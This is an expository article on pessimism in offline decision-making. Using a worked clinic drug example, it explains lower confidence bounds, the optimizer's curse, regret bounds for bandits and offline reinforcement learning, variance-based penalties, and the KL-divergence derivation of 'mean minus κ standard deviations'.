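# Pessimism and lower confidence bounds: penalising uncertainty when choosing actions from limited data

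## Why acting on the best estimate goes wrong

In statistics and machine learning, pessimism means choosing between options using deliberately cautious estimates of their value. The usual cautious estimate is a lower confidence bound (LCB), which is the estimated value minus a multiple of the uncertainty in that estimate. This subtracts little from an option with a good record over many trials, but a lot from one that looks excellent after only three or four, which often drops down the ranking as a result.

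The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Researchers accept this but disagree about what to do when someone has to act on existing data with no chance to test first, which is where penalising uncertainty matters most. Some subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Others keep new decisions close to those made when the data was collected. Others hold that a decision-maker with well-founded beliefs should maximise expected value and accept the risk.

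### Choosing from a fixed record

An offline decision problem is one where an action or a policy must be chosen using a fixed set of past data, without running further trials first. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every situation, such as "low dose for patients over seventy, high dose for everyone else". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives three examples of offline problems: a hospital that cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, a central bank that cannot experiment with interest rates, and a firm with ten years of transaction logs that wants better prices without running new experiments on its customers.

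Computer scientists study the general version of this problem as offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical case in which the data consists of real patients' treatment histories and the recorded actions are the treatments their physicians chose. The aim is usually to do better than the physicians. That requires estimating what would have happened under treatments they did not choose, and the records contain the least information about those treatments.

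Suppose a clinic has to decide which of two drugs to give its next patient. Both treat the same condition, and the clinic has recorded an improvement score for each past patient. The 100 patients who took drug A averaged 1.0, and the four who took drug B averaged 1.3. Individual scores vary around each drug's true average with a standard deviation of 1.

After seeing the records, a statistician would describe her beliefs about each drug's true average with a probability distribution called the posterior. Its centre is the posterior mean, and its spread is the posterior standard deviation. If she knew next to nothing beforehand, the posterior mean is the recorded average, and the posterior standard deviation is the individual scatter divided by the square root of the number of patients. That gives option A a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and option B a mean of 1.3 and a standard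 deviation of 0.5. We assume both posteriors are normal and independent.

These standard deviations measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Variation between patients is separate, and more data would not reduce it. The next patient on drug A might score 2.4 or −0.6, even though the clinic knows A's average to within about 0.2. Responses vary as much on A as on B here, so the LCB penalises the two drugs differently only because the clinic knows their averages with different precision. Penalising B because its patients vary would instead express a dislike of risk.

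The greedy rule picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it picks B. Regret, the usual measure of how much a choice loses, is the true average reward of the best available action minus that of the chosen one. If A's true average is 1.0, prescribing B has a regret of 0.4 per patient when B's true average is 0.6, and zero when it is 1.3. Under the posteriors, B's true average minus A's has mean 0.3 and standard deviation √(0.5² + 0.1²), about 0.51, so B is worse than A with probability about 0.28.

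### The optimizer's curse

Decision-makers seldom compare two options that they fixed in advance. They survey many options and then look closely at whichever came top. At face value, 0.28 is not alarming and B looks like a reasonable bet, but that reading ignores how B was selected.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the highest of several estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. This happens because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive. In their simplest illustration, all the options have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. With ten options, the highest estimate averages about 1.54. It is too high unless all ten errors are negative, which happens less than once in a thousand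 times. The bias grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly: it is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five, and only a little over 2 for thirty.

The curse does not depend on the options being equal or the errors normal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a proof that takes one line. Write v for an estimate and t for a true value, let w be the option with the highest estimate and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

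v(w) − t(w) ≥ v(w) − t(b) ≥ v(b) − t(b).

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than w. The last term averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased, so the winner's average overestimate cannot be negative.

The size of the overestimate depends on how far apart the options' true values are. Equal options are the worst case, since luck alone decides between them. When one option is clearly better, it usually has the highest estimate, and that estimate is about right. But the overestimate shrinks more slowly as the options move apart than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, they gave an expected overestimate of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced that figure to an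 error in their simulation and replaced it with 0.54. Even with that separation, the best option has the highest estimate only 73% of the time.

Shared errors weaken the curse. If a company compares several ways to develop one oil field, every estimate may use the same guess about how much oil is there. A wrong guess then shifts all the estimates together, without making one option look better than the others.

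The bias also occurs in randomised experiments whenever someone tests several treatments and reports the measured effect of the best one. One correction, cross-fitting, picks the winner on one part of the data and measures its effect on another. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), cross-fitting performs best when the treatments are similar, while resampling methods often achieve low error when the treatments differ moderately. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing them, which removes the bias if the prior is sound.

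### When a high estimate does harm

Overestimation does no harm by itself. In the example with ten equal options, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 1.54 on average, but the decision-maker's regret is zero because no other choice would have been better. Overestimation does harm when the estimate of an inferior option is noisy enough to come out highest, so that she chooses it over a better one.

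Acting on the best estimate goes wrong most easily when the evidence is uneven. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates this with a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a choice among options ("arms"), each of which gives a random reward around an unknown average. An arm with very few samples can have the highest estimated average by chance, even when the data contains many samples of a better arm.

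Suppose the clinic compares drug A, which has 100 records and a true average of 1.0, with nine rarely used drugs, each with four records and a true average of only 0.5. Each rare drug's recorded average has a standard error of 0.5, so the highest of the nine will be about 1.24 on average. The greedy rule therefore picks one of the inferior drugs more than three times in four. Drug B's recorded average of 1.3 from four patients looks much like the highest of these nine, and a posterior that starts from no prior knowledge does not adjust for that possibility.

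### Why offline learners cannot correct the mistake

If the clinic could keep experimenting, overestimating B would do little harm, because the clinic would try B on more patients and their results would correct the estimate. If B's true average is 0.6, twelve more patients on B would bring its record to sixteen and lower its observed average to about 0.78. The clinic would then go back to A, with a regret of 0.4 for each of those twelve patients.

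Underestimates do not correct themselves in this way, because a greedy learner never tries an option that looks bad. Many online algorithms, which gather data as they act, therefore add a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated value, an approach called optimism in the face of uncertainty. With a bonus of one standard deviation, B would score 1.8 against 1.1 for A, so the learner would try B and either benefit or soon find out that B is bad. Offline, the decision-maker cannot learn from a trial of B before committing, so the bonus has no benefit. Jiang and Xie describe offline pessimism as the opposite principle, because it keeps the learner within the existing data, whereas optimism pushes the learner away from it.

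The problem is worse when actions follow one another. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the highest estimated value among the next available actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking this maximum selects overestimates, possibly for actions absent from the dataset, and that these errors then feed into the estimates for earlier steps. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that unfamiliar actions tend to introduce larger errors because they carry more epistemic uncertainty. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a program learned to control a simulated running robot from a fixed dataset. Its performance first improved, then fell sharply with further training, while its value estimates became increasingly wrong. A larger dataset did not generally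 prevent the collapse.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of learning without acting. They trained pairs of identical learning programs on 57 Atari video games. One program played, and both learned from the resulting data, in the same batches and the same order. The passive program generally failed to learn adequately from data that was good enough for the one that played. In a harsher version, they made an exact copy of a partly trained player, stopped training the original, and kept training the copy on the original's games. The copy quickly got worse at all but the easiest games.

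In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive program strongly overestimated some values, as expected from the account above. But when Ostrovski and colleagues gave it the active program's value estimates to learn from, the overestimation disappeared and most of the performance gap remained. They concluded that overestimation worsens the failure but isn't its root cause, which they attributed mainly to neural networks extrapolating wrongly to actions that are rare in the data. Passive programs did better relative to their active counterparts when the active ones took more random actions. A penalty on uncertainty therefore addresses part of the problem directly, but it addresses the rest only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the network extrapolates badly.

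### Subtracting a penalty

The LCB rule reverses the sign of the online bonus. For each action a with posterior mean μ(a) and posterior standard deviation σ(a), compute

LCB(a) = μ(a) − κσ(a)

and choose the action with the highest result. The penalty multiple κ is the number of standard deviations to subtract, and κ = 0 gives back the greedy rule. Where there is no explicit posterior, a count of the data can stand in for one: Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, describes a penalty roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of times the action appears in the dataset.

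For the clinic's two drugs the rule gives:

| κ | LCB of A | LCB of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 1.30 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | B |
| 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.925 | tie |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | A |

B's estimated value is 0.3 higher than A's and its standard deviation is 0.4 higher, so the choice switches to A once κ exceeds 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. We can't yet tell whether 0.75 is too cautious or not cautious enough. If the posteriors are right, B still has a 0.72 probability of being the better drug.

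In the example with nine rare drugs, setting κ = 2 cuts the chance of prescribing an inferior one from more than three in four to about one in twenty, and theorems show that the LCB rule gives this kind of protection more generally. But the same rule can also pass over a better drug. If one of the nine had a true average of 1.5, well above A's, but only four records, the rule would pass it over roughly seven times in ten.

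The penalty also doesn't change the choice when every option is equally uncertain. If B had 100 records, as A does, both drugs would lose the same 0.1κ, the gap would stay at 0.3, and B would win at every κ. Smith and Winkler's ten equal options all have the same error, so the LCB rule picks the same option as the greedy rule. Subtracting 1.54 from the winner's estimate would correct the forecast but would not change the decision.

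## The case for subtracting a penalty

The case for the LCB rule rests on which estimation errors can cause a loss, not on examples where it chooses well, since it sometimes passes over the better drug. The greedy rule can choose badly if it overestimates any one option. As long as the bounds hold, the LCB rule's loss is at most the amount by which it underestimates the best option.

### Splitting the loss into three terms

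The derivation takes two lines in Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*. Write t(a) for the true average reward of action a, and L(a) for whatever score the decision-maker uses to rank actions. Let a* be the action that is truly best and â the action with the highest score. Adding and subtracting the two scores splits the regret into three terms:

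t(a*) − t(â) = [t(a*) − L(a*)] + [L(a*) − L(â)] + [L(â) − t(â)].

This is an identity, so it holds for any scores. The first bracket is the amount by which the score underestimates the best action. The second is never positive, because â has the highest score. The third is the amount by which the score overestimates the chosen action.

Under the greedy rule, the scores are the plain estimates. The third bracket is then the overestimate of the chosen action's value, which the optimizer's curse pushes above zero. If the clinic's drug A has a true average of 1.0 and drug B has one of 0.6, the greedy rule picks B, and the brackets are 0, −0.3 and 0.7, which sum to a regret of 0.4.

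Now suppose that every score lies at or below the true value. The third bracket can't be positive either, which leaves

t(a*) − t(â) ≤ t(a*) − L(a*).

The regret is at most the amount by which the best action's score underestimates its true value, and no other action appears in this bound. The clinic could add fifty drugs with very vague records without increasing the bound, as long as each one's score was below its true value.

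Now suppose B's true average is 1.2, so B is the better drug. With κ = 2 the scores are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, so the rule wrongly picks A, and the regret is 0.2. The bound is much looser, at 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, because B has so few records. But Jiang and Xie point out that the argument also works with any other action in place of a*. A's score is 0.2 below its true value, so the chosen drug is at most 0.2 worse than A, and A is 0.2 worse than B, which gives a bound of 0.4. The regret is therefore limited even when the best drug has few records, as long as a well-recorded drug is nearly as good.

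Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a version that covers any kind of score. Their bound on regret has two parts. The first is small if the score is roughly right for at least one good action. The second is the largest overestimate of any action. Subtracting a penalty makes the first part larger and the second smaller. This is usually a good trade when there are many actions with uneven records, because the list is much more likely to include one good action with a decent record than to be free of large overestimates.

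### How large the penalty has to be

The argument works only if the chosen action's score is below its true value. Because the choice depends on the data, proofs usually require every action's score to be below its true value at once. With normal errors and κ = 2, a single bound holds about 97.7% of the time, but ten independent bounds all hold only about 79% of the time. Raising that 79% to 95% requires a κ of about 2.6.

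Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use a penalty that does not require normal errors. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n such rewards is likely to stray from the true average. For K actions, with N(a) records of action a, the penalty is

b(a) = √( log(2K/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

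where δ is the probability one will accept that some bound fails. An action with no records gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1. With two actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.15 for an action with 100 records and 0.74 for one with four.

Researchers call this a count-based penalty because it varies between actions only with the number of records. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. With no prior knowledge, b(a) is therefore at least √(2 log(2K/δ)) posterior standard deviations, and this multiple is the minimum corresponding value of κ. It is about 3.0 for two actions and 4.6 for a thousand, so the required κ grows slowly with the number of actions.

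A penalty that is too large also does harm, because it lowers the score of the best action along with the rest. Li and colleagues make this explicit by scoring each policy at its lowest value under any reward function in a confidence set, a set of reward functions that the data has not ruled out. (A cap on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, also produces such a set.) The set has to contain the true reward function, and the smaller it is, the smaller the possible loss. They compared a family of such sets for rewards that are linear in known features, and the one that generalises the count-based rule had a guarantee at least as good as any other, up to logarithmic factors.

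### A bandit that defeats the greedy rule

Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a bandit where the greedy rule fails even though the data looks favourable. The best arm always pays 0.5. The other arms pay 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing, so their true average is 0.25. Nearly all the data comes from the best arm, but an inferior arm may appear just once. If that draw pays 1, the inferior arm's recorded average is 1, and the greedy rule picks it.

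With one such arm, this happens a quarter of the time. With ten, each drawn once, at least one pays 1 in about 94% of datasets. Suppose 490 of 500 records come from the best arm and δ is 1/500. The penalty for a single draw is about 2.16, so an arm whose only draw paid 1 scores −1.16. The best arm's penalty is about 0.10 and it scores 0.40, so the LCB rule picks it.

More data doesn't always fix the greedy rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that for any dataset size of 500 or more, there is a bandit where the best arm supplies at least ten elevenths of the data on average, yet the greedy rule's expected regret is nearly 0.3. The bandit can change with the dataset size, so an inferior arm can stay rare however large the dataset is.

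Their guarantee for the LCB rule depends on a coverage coefficient, C*. In a bandit, C* is one divided by the best arm's share of the data, so an arm that supplies a tenth of the records has C* = 10. The proof follows from the three-term split. The best arm's estimate may be too low by b(a*), and the rule then subtracts another b(a*), so the underestimate is at most 2b(a*). With N records in all, the best arm will very probably have at least half its expected number, which is N/(2C*). Putting that into the penalty formula gives

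regret ≤ 2√( C* log(2K/δ) / N ),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided that N is at least 8C* log(1/δ). With ten arms, 10,000 records, C* = 10 and δ = 0.05, the regret is at most about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving that takes four times as much data, or a dataset of the same size in which the best arm's share is four times as large.

This guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, which means the data must cover one good policy well, however thinly it covers the others. The LCB rule's theoretical advantage depends on measuring difficulty this way, because greedy and even optimistic rules achieve the same worst-case rate over all bandits with given sample counts.

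### When copying the commonest action does better

Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that when C* is 2 or more, no rule can improve on the LCB rule's worst-case regret by more than a logarithmic factor. But when C* is below 2, the best arm supplies more than half the data on average, and someone who knows this can pick the arm with the most records. That rule's regret falls exponentially as data accumulates. With C* = 1.5 and 200 records, its expected regret is below 0.00001, while 1/√200, which sets the scale of the LCB guarantee, is 0.07.

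Changing the penalty does not solve the problem. As κ grows, the penalties outweigh the estimates, and the LCB rule ends up choosing the arm recorded most often. To match the exponential rate at C* = 1.5, the penalty has to grow as a power of the dataset size, but a penalty that large makes the rule needlessly slow to improve on a bandit with C* = 6. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no setting is best for both. Optimistic rules for online learning don't have this weakness in bandits, so offline pessimism is not simply their counterpart.

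Picking the most-recorded arm is risky without outside knowledge, because it fails completely once C* exceeds 2, and you can't tell from the data alone which arm is best. The LCB rule's weakness also disappears when there is more than one kind of situation. Suppose a clinic treats S types of patient and can choose a different drug for each. The table gives the worst-case regret in each case, leaving out constants and logarithms.

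| Problem | Coverage | LCB rule | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One situation | C* of 2 or more | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| One situation | C* from 1 to 2 | about √(C*/N) | exponentially small in N |
| S situations, S at least 2 | any C* | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | the same |

The S/N term comes from patient types for whom the best drug never appears in the records. No rule can avoid that loss, so none can achieve an exponential rate. When C* = 1, the data comes entirely from an expert who always chose correctly, and the LCB rule learns as fast as a program that copies the expert, without assuming that the expert was good.

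These results describe how fast regret shrinks, but they are a poor guide to choosing κ. In the theorem for several situations, the penalty is √(2000 log(2SK/δ)/N(s,a)), where N(s,a) is the number of records of action a in situation s. With ten patient types, two drugs and δ = 0.001, a drug with 100 records for some patient type would get a penalty of nearly 15, even though rewards range only from 0 to 1. With that penalty, the choice of drug would depend almost entirely on the number of records.

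### Penalties over a sequence of decisions

Most treatments involve several decisions. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended the argument to a problem with H steps. At each step the decision-maker observes a state, such as a patient's current condition, and takes an action. The action earns a reward between 0 and 1 and leads to a new state that depends partly on chance.

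The standard method works backwards from the last step and, like Q-learning, values an action at its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. This calculation is a Bellman backup. Jin and colleagues estimate both parts from the data and subtract a penalty Γ each time:

Q(s,a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s,a).

Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a penalty, Γ, from the estimated backup and limits the result, Q, to the possible range, from zero to the number of steps left. It then chooses the action with the highest Q in each state, and that Q becomes the state's value when the calculation moves back one step. Γ must be large enough that, with high probability, it is at least the size of the error in the estimated backup for every state, action and step at once.

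The values are then pessimistic at every step. At the last step, the penalty exceeds the estimation error, so the values are too low. One step earlier, the backup starts from these low values and subtracts a penalty that exceeds its own error, so its result is also too low. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

Jin and colleagues split the loss into three parts that match the three brackets. They call the chosen policy's overestimate "spurious correlation", because the same data determines both the errors and the choice. Penalties eliminate this part. What remains depends on the best policy's own path:

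loss ≤ 2 × (the sum of Γ over the H steps, averaged over the states and actions the best policy visits).

The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the bandit. If the best course of treatment takes three visits with penalties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the loss is at most twice their sum, or 1.0 out of a possible 3. Large penalties on other courses of treatment don't affect this bound.

The theorem assumes very little about how people collected the data. The records must come from the environment where the policy will act, but the people making the decisions may have changed their methods along the way. The theorem still holds where coverage is poor, but the penalties in the bound are large. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, Jin and colleagues proved that no method can improve on their guarantee in the worst case by more than factors that depend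 on d and H.

Guarantees for methods without penalties require a much stronger condition, all-policy coverage, which means the data must cover every policy the method might choose. Jiang and Xie give an example in which each sequence of actions leads down a different branch of a tree. With two actions and 20 steps, there are over a million branches, and however the data is collected, the coverage coefficient for the worst-covered branch is at least the number of branches. Single-policy coverage only requires the data to represent one good branch well.

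### Why variance gives tighter bounds

A count-based penalty assumes the worst about how much outcomes vary. With H steps, the value of what follows an action could in principle be anything from 0 to about H, so the penalty is roughly H/√n for a state and action with n records. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, showed that this is often far too cautious. They replaced it with a penalty based on Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance observed in the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their penalty is

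√(variance / n) + H/n,

where the variance is that of the reward plus the next state's estimated value.

In a ten-step problem where the best policy's states and actions each have 10,000 records, the count-based penalty is 10/100 = 0.1 per step. Doubling the sum over ten steps gives a bound of 2 out of a possible 10. If the standard deviation of reward plus next value is 1, the Bernstein penalty is 0.01 + 0.001 per step, which gives a bound of 0.22.

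This still penalises epistemic uncertainty, not risk, because the penalty shrinks as records are added. The clinic's posterior standard deviations already take account of the scatter between patients in this way, whereas the count-based penalty is in effect set for the largest possible scatter.

The improvement grows with the number of steps. Adding up H penalties of size H/√n gives H²/√n. But total reward can't exceed H, so its variance can't exceed H², and the per-step variances of the best policy add up to no more than that. The penalties are largest in total when this variance is spread evenly over the H steps, which gives a sum of at most H^1.5/√n. The data needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as H³ instead of H⁴, and Yin and Wang point to earlier work proving that H³ is the best possible in the worst case. Ignoring constants, a 20-step problem needs one twentieth as much data.

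In a fully deterministic system the variance is zero, so only the H/n part of the penalty remains, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/n, much faster than 1/√n. A count-based penalty doesn't benefit from the zero variance, because it depends only on the number of records.

Better penalties cannot make up for missing data. Yin and Wang mention a clumsy doctor who uses the same treatment every time, so the records contain nothing about a better one. They treat every unrecorded action as if it led to a dead end with no further reward. Suppose the best policy takes an unrecorded action at the third of ten steps with probability 0.2. Their bound then includes a loss of 0.2 for that step and each of the seven after it, or 1.6 in total, and more records of the same kind will not reduce that loss.

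### The 2020 argument and its experiments

Buckman and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that naive methods, which take the data at face value, need data that is informative about every policy. Their bound on a naive method's loss includes the uncertainty about a good policy plus the largest uncertainty about any policy. A penalty of strength α, between 0 and 1, multiplies the first term by 1 + α and the second by 1 − α. If the uncertainty is 0.1 for an optimal policy and 2.0 for the least-known policy, the bound is 2.1 with no penalty and 0.2 with the full penalty.

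In this formula, more pessimism never makes the bound worse, but Buckman and colleagues say that an intermediate amount generally works best. Both can be true because the bound describes the worst case, and typical problems may be easier.

They also argued that real problems tend to resemble the worst case. Most policies are bad, and limited data leaves the value of most of them highly uncertain. A naive method will therefore overestimate some policies and probably choose a bad one. This argument is plausible for a robot with millions of possible behaviours, but less convincing for a clinic choosing between two established drugs, where neither is likely to be terrible.

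Their experiments compared methods while varying how the data was collected. The first set used a gridworld, a small simulated grid where a program moves from square to square and can count every state and action exactly. In one experiment, the dataset had 2,000 moves, and the policy that collected them ranged from random to optimal. In another, the policy made half its moves optimally and half at random, and the dataset ranged from one move to 200,000.

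The methods' ranking depended heavily on the data. Naive learning did well when the data was exploratory and badly when it came from a nearly deterministic policy, even a very good one. Imitation, which copies the recorded behaviour, did well only if that behaviour was good. The theory predicted that an uncertainty penalty would beat the other methods and approach the optimum as data accumulated, and the results fit this pattern. A fourth method, which penalised departures from the recorded behaviour, improved somewhat on imitation, but its penalty doesn't shrink with more data, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum.

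The second set of experiments trained neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 recorded moves per dataset. Naive learning again did well on exploratory data and poorly on data from a near-optimal player, while imitation showed the opposite pattern. The pessimistic method roughly matched imitation on near-optimal data and improved on it somewhat when the data was more exploratory. The exception was Freeway, where the pessimistic method barely improved on imitation, even though naive learning was close to optimal on data from a player that mixed good moves with a moderate number of random ones.

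Only the gridworld tests the LCB idea directly. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues knew of no useful way to compute uncertainty for a neural network, so for the games they penalised departures from recorded behaviour. Freeway therefore shows the drawback of that penalty, which one that shrank where data was plentiful might have avoided. Buckman and colleagues expected such shrinking penalties to make methods that stay close to the data obsolete once someone found a useful way to compute uncertainty for neural networks.

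### Where the theory stands

In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of high-probability guarantees, Steier (2025) reports that for problems with a manageable number of states and actions, pessimistic methods need as little data in the worst case as any method can, up to logarithmic factors. Steier identifies coverage as the usual obstacle in offline problems. Even a model with five features needs an enormous dataset if the coverage coefficient is 10,000. As a rule of thumb, Steier suggests using pessimistic methods if the estimated coefficient is below 30, checking the result carefully if it is between 30 and 100, and waiting for more data before deploying a new policy if it is above 100.

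The guarantees are weaker when the model is wrong. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship can have very small error bars, given plenty of data, and still be wrong almost everywhere. As Steier notes, pessimism can't correct this error, because the penalty is small where data is plentiful. In the three-term split, the scores may no longer be below the true values, so the third bracket can be positive again.

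Coverage is also harder to measure in large problems with a sequence of decisions than in a bandit, where you can count how often each arm appears in the data. How well the data covers a policy depends on which states the policy would reach, and that depends on the unknown environment. Jiang and Xie describe a way round this, which is to consider every value function roughly consistent with the data and score each policy by the lowest value among them. The guarantee again needs only single-policy coverage. But finding that lowest value is a hard optimisation problem for neural networks, and practical versions use simpler updates that the theorem doesn't cover.

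Pessimistic value iteration is easier to run with a neural network, but it needs a reliable error bound for every state and action, which is available for linear models. A common shortcut for neural networks is to compute the penalty from the last layer's features as if they were the fixed features of a linear model, but according to Jiang and Xie this breaks the guarantee. Steier concludes that such guarantees are largely absent for neural networks of ordinary width, though the survey still recommends pessimism for them as a safeguard.

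## The penalty as a worst case near a reference model

The formula "mean minus κ standard deviations" can also be derived without the high-probability error bounds that the theorems about the LCB rule rely on. The decision-maker starts with a reference model, the probability distribution she provisionally trusts, and works out the lowest expected reward each option could have under any distribution within a chosen distance of it. She chooses that distance, and it determines κ.

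### An adversary with a limited budget

In the clinic's case, the reference model P is the posterior, which has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for drug A, and a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for drug B. The posterior may be wrong, for example if the statistician started from a poor prior or if the four patients on B were unusually healthy. To guard against such errors, she imagines an adversary who sees which drug she picks and then replaces P with a distribution Q chosen to make that drug's expected score as low as possible.

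An adversary without limits could make any drug look terrible. The usual limit is on the KL divergence of Q from P,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(r) log( Q(r) / P(r) ),

with an integral in place of the sum when r is continuous. This is the average, under Q, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when Q and P are the same, and it grows as Q puts more weight on values that are unlikely under P. The divergence radius ρ is the largest KL divergence the adversary may use, and the distributions within that radius form a "KL ball" around P. An action's worst-case value is its lowest expected reward over the ball, and the decision-maker picks the action whose worst-case value is highest.

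The three-term split of regret applies here too. If a better-informed statistician's beliefs Q lie inside the ball, then the expected regret under Q is at most the gap between the best action's expected reward and its worst-case value. This bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, because one assumption about Q covers them all. But it requires ρ to be large enough for the ball to contain Q. Q also can't put all its probability on the true value, because such a distribution has infinite KL divergence from any normal distribution.

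### The exponential tilt

The search for the worst Q covers infinitely many distributions, but it has an explicit solution. An online economics lecture, QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, derives it with a Lagrange multiplier. Instead of capping the divergence, charge the adversary a price β for each unit of it, so that the adversary minimises

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖P).

The minimum is at

Q*(r) = P(r) exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(−r/β)].

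To check this, take the log of Q* and substitute. For every Q,

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖P) = β KL(Q‖Q*) − β log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so the adversary's best choice is Q* and the minimum is −β log Z.

Q* is an exponential tilt of P. The tilt multiplies each probability by a factor that shrinks as the reward rises, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Hansen and Sargent (2023) note in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* that it has been called a statistical version of Murphy's law, because the more desirable an outcome is, the more its probability falls.

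Suppose a drug's true average is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and β is 1. The tilt multiplies these probabilities by 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and after rescaling they are about 0.53, 0.39 and 0.07. The expected score drops from 1 to 0.54, and the divergence is 0.22.

Q* also solves the capped problem. If another distribution had a divergence of 0.22 or less and a mean below 0.54, its total would be lower than that of Q*, but Q* has the lowest possible total. Lowering β strengthens the tilt and increases the divergence, so we can solve the problem for a given cap ρ by lowering β until the divergence reaches ρ.

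### From the tilt to κ

When P is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, multiplying its bell curve by exp(−r/β) produces another bell curve of the same width, centred σ²/β lower. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same σ, whose centres are a distance d apart, is d²/(2σ²). Setting this equal to ρ gives d = σ√(2ρ), so the worst-case mean is

μ − σ√(2ρ).

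This is the lower confidence bound with κ = √(2ρ), so doubling κ requires four times the radius. Radii of 0.5, 2 and 4.5 give κ = 1, 2 and 3. The clinic's switch from B to A at κ = 0.75 corresponds to a radius of about 0.28. The worst-case distribution is also normal, even though the adversary could choose one of any shape.

By symmetry, the highest mean in the ball is μ + κσ. The chosen action is therefore at most 2κσ worse than the best action under any Q in the ball, where σ is the best action's standard deviation.

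### Pricing divergence instead of capping it

A decision-maker can also keep the price β fixed and drop the cap. Each action's score is then the lowest total the adversary can reach,

−β log E_P[exp(−r/β)],

which for a normal reference model is μ − σ²/(2β). The adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β, and the charge for divergence adds half of that back.

For the clinic, A scores 1.0 − 0.005/β and B scores 1.3 − 0.125/β. Both score 0.9875 at β = 0.4. The rule based on these scores picks B when β is above 0.4 and A when it is below.

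One form subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation and the other a multiple of the variance because the first caps the adversary's divergence and the second penalises it. Lowering a normal mean by d produces a divergence of d²/(2σ²), so a given reduction produces much less divergence for a drug whose average is poorly known. With a cap, the adversary can lower either drug's mean by the same number of standard deviations. With a penalty of β per unit of divergence, the adversary lowers the mean until a further small reduction would add as much penalty as it takes off the mean. That happens at d = σ²/β, which gives a larger divergence for the less certain drug. At β = 0.4, the divergence is 0.03 for A and 0.78 for B, 25 times as much.

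No single multiplier therefore reproduces a given κ for options with different uncertainty. At the radius where A and B tie, the matching multiplier is 0.13 for A and 0.67 for B. More generally, QuantEcon notes that the implied multiplier depends on the plan under evaluation when the radius is fixed, and that the implied radius depends on the plan when the multiplier is fixed.

The two forms also respond differently to a change of units, because β has the units of reward and ρ has none. Suppose the clinic records improvement on a scale ten times as large, so that A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and B has 13 and 5. The capped rule's scores and penalties both grow tenfold, so its choice stays the same for every ρ. The priced rule's penalty is proportional to the variance, which grows a hundredfold. At β = 1 the priced rule chose B on the old scale, by 1.175 to 0.995, but on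 the new scale it chooses A, by 9.5 to 0.5, unless β is also multiplied by ten.

The capped and priced rules also treat bundles of independent gambles differently. At κ = 1, the capped rule scores a gamble with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 at −0.7, so it prefers a certain 0. But 16 such gambles together have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of only 4, so the rule scores the bundle at 0.8 and accepts it. The bundle does better because the adversary has to spread one budget over all 16 gambles. Under the priced rule, variances add up, so the bundle's score is 16 times that of one gamble, and the rule rejects the bundle whenever it rejects a single gamble.

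### Maxmin and multiplier preferences

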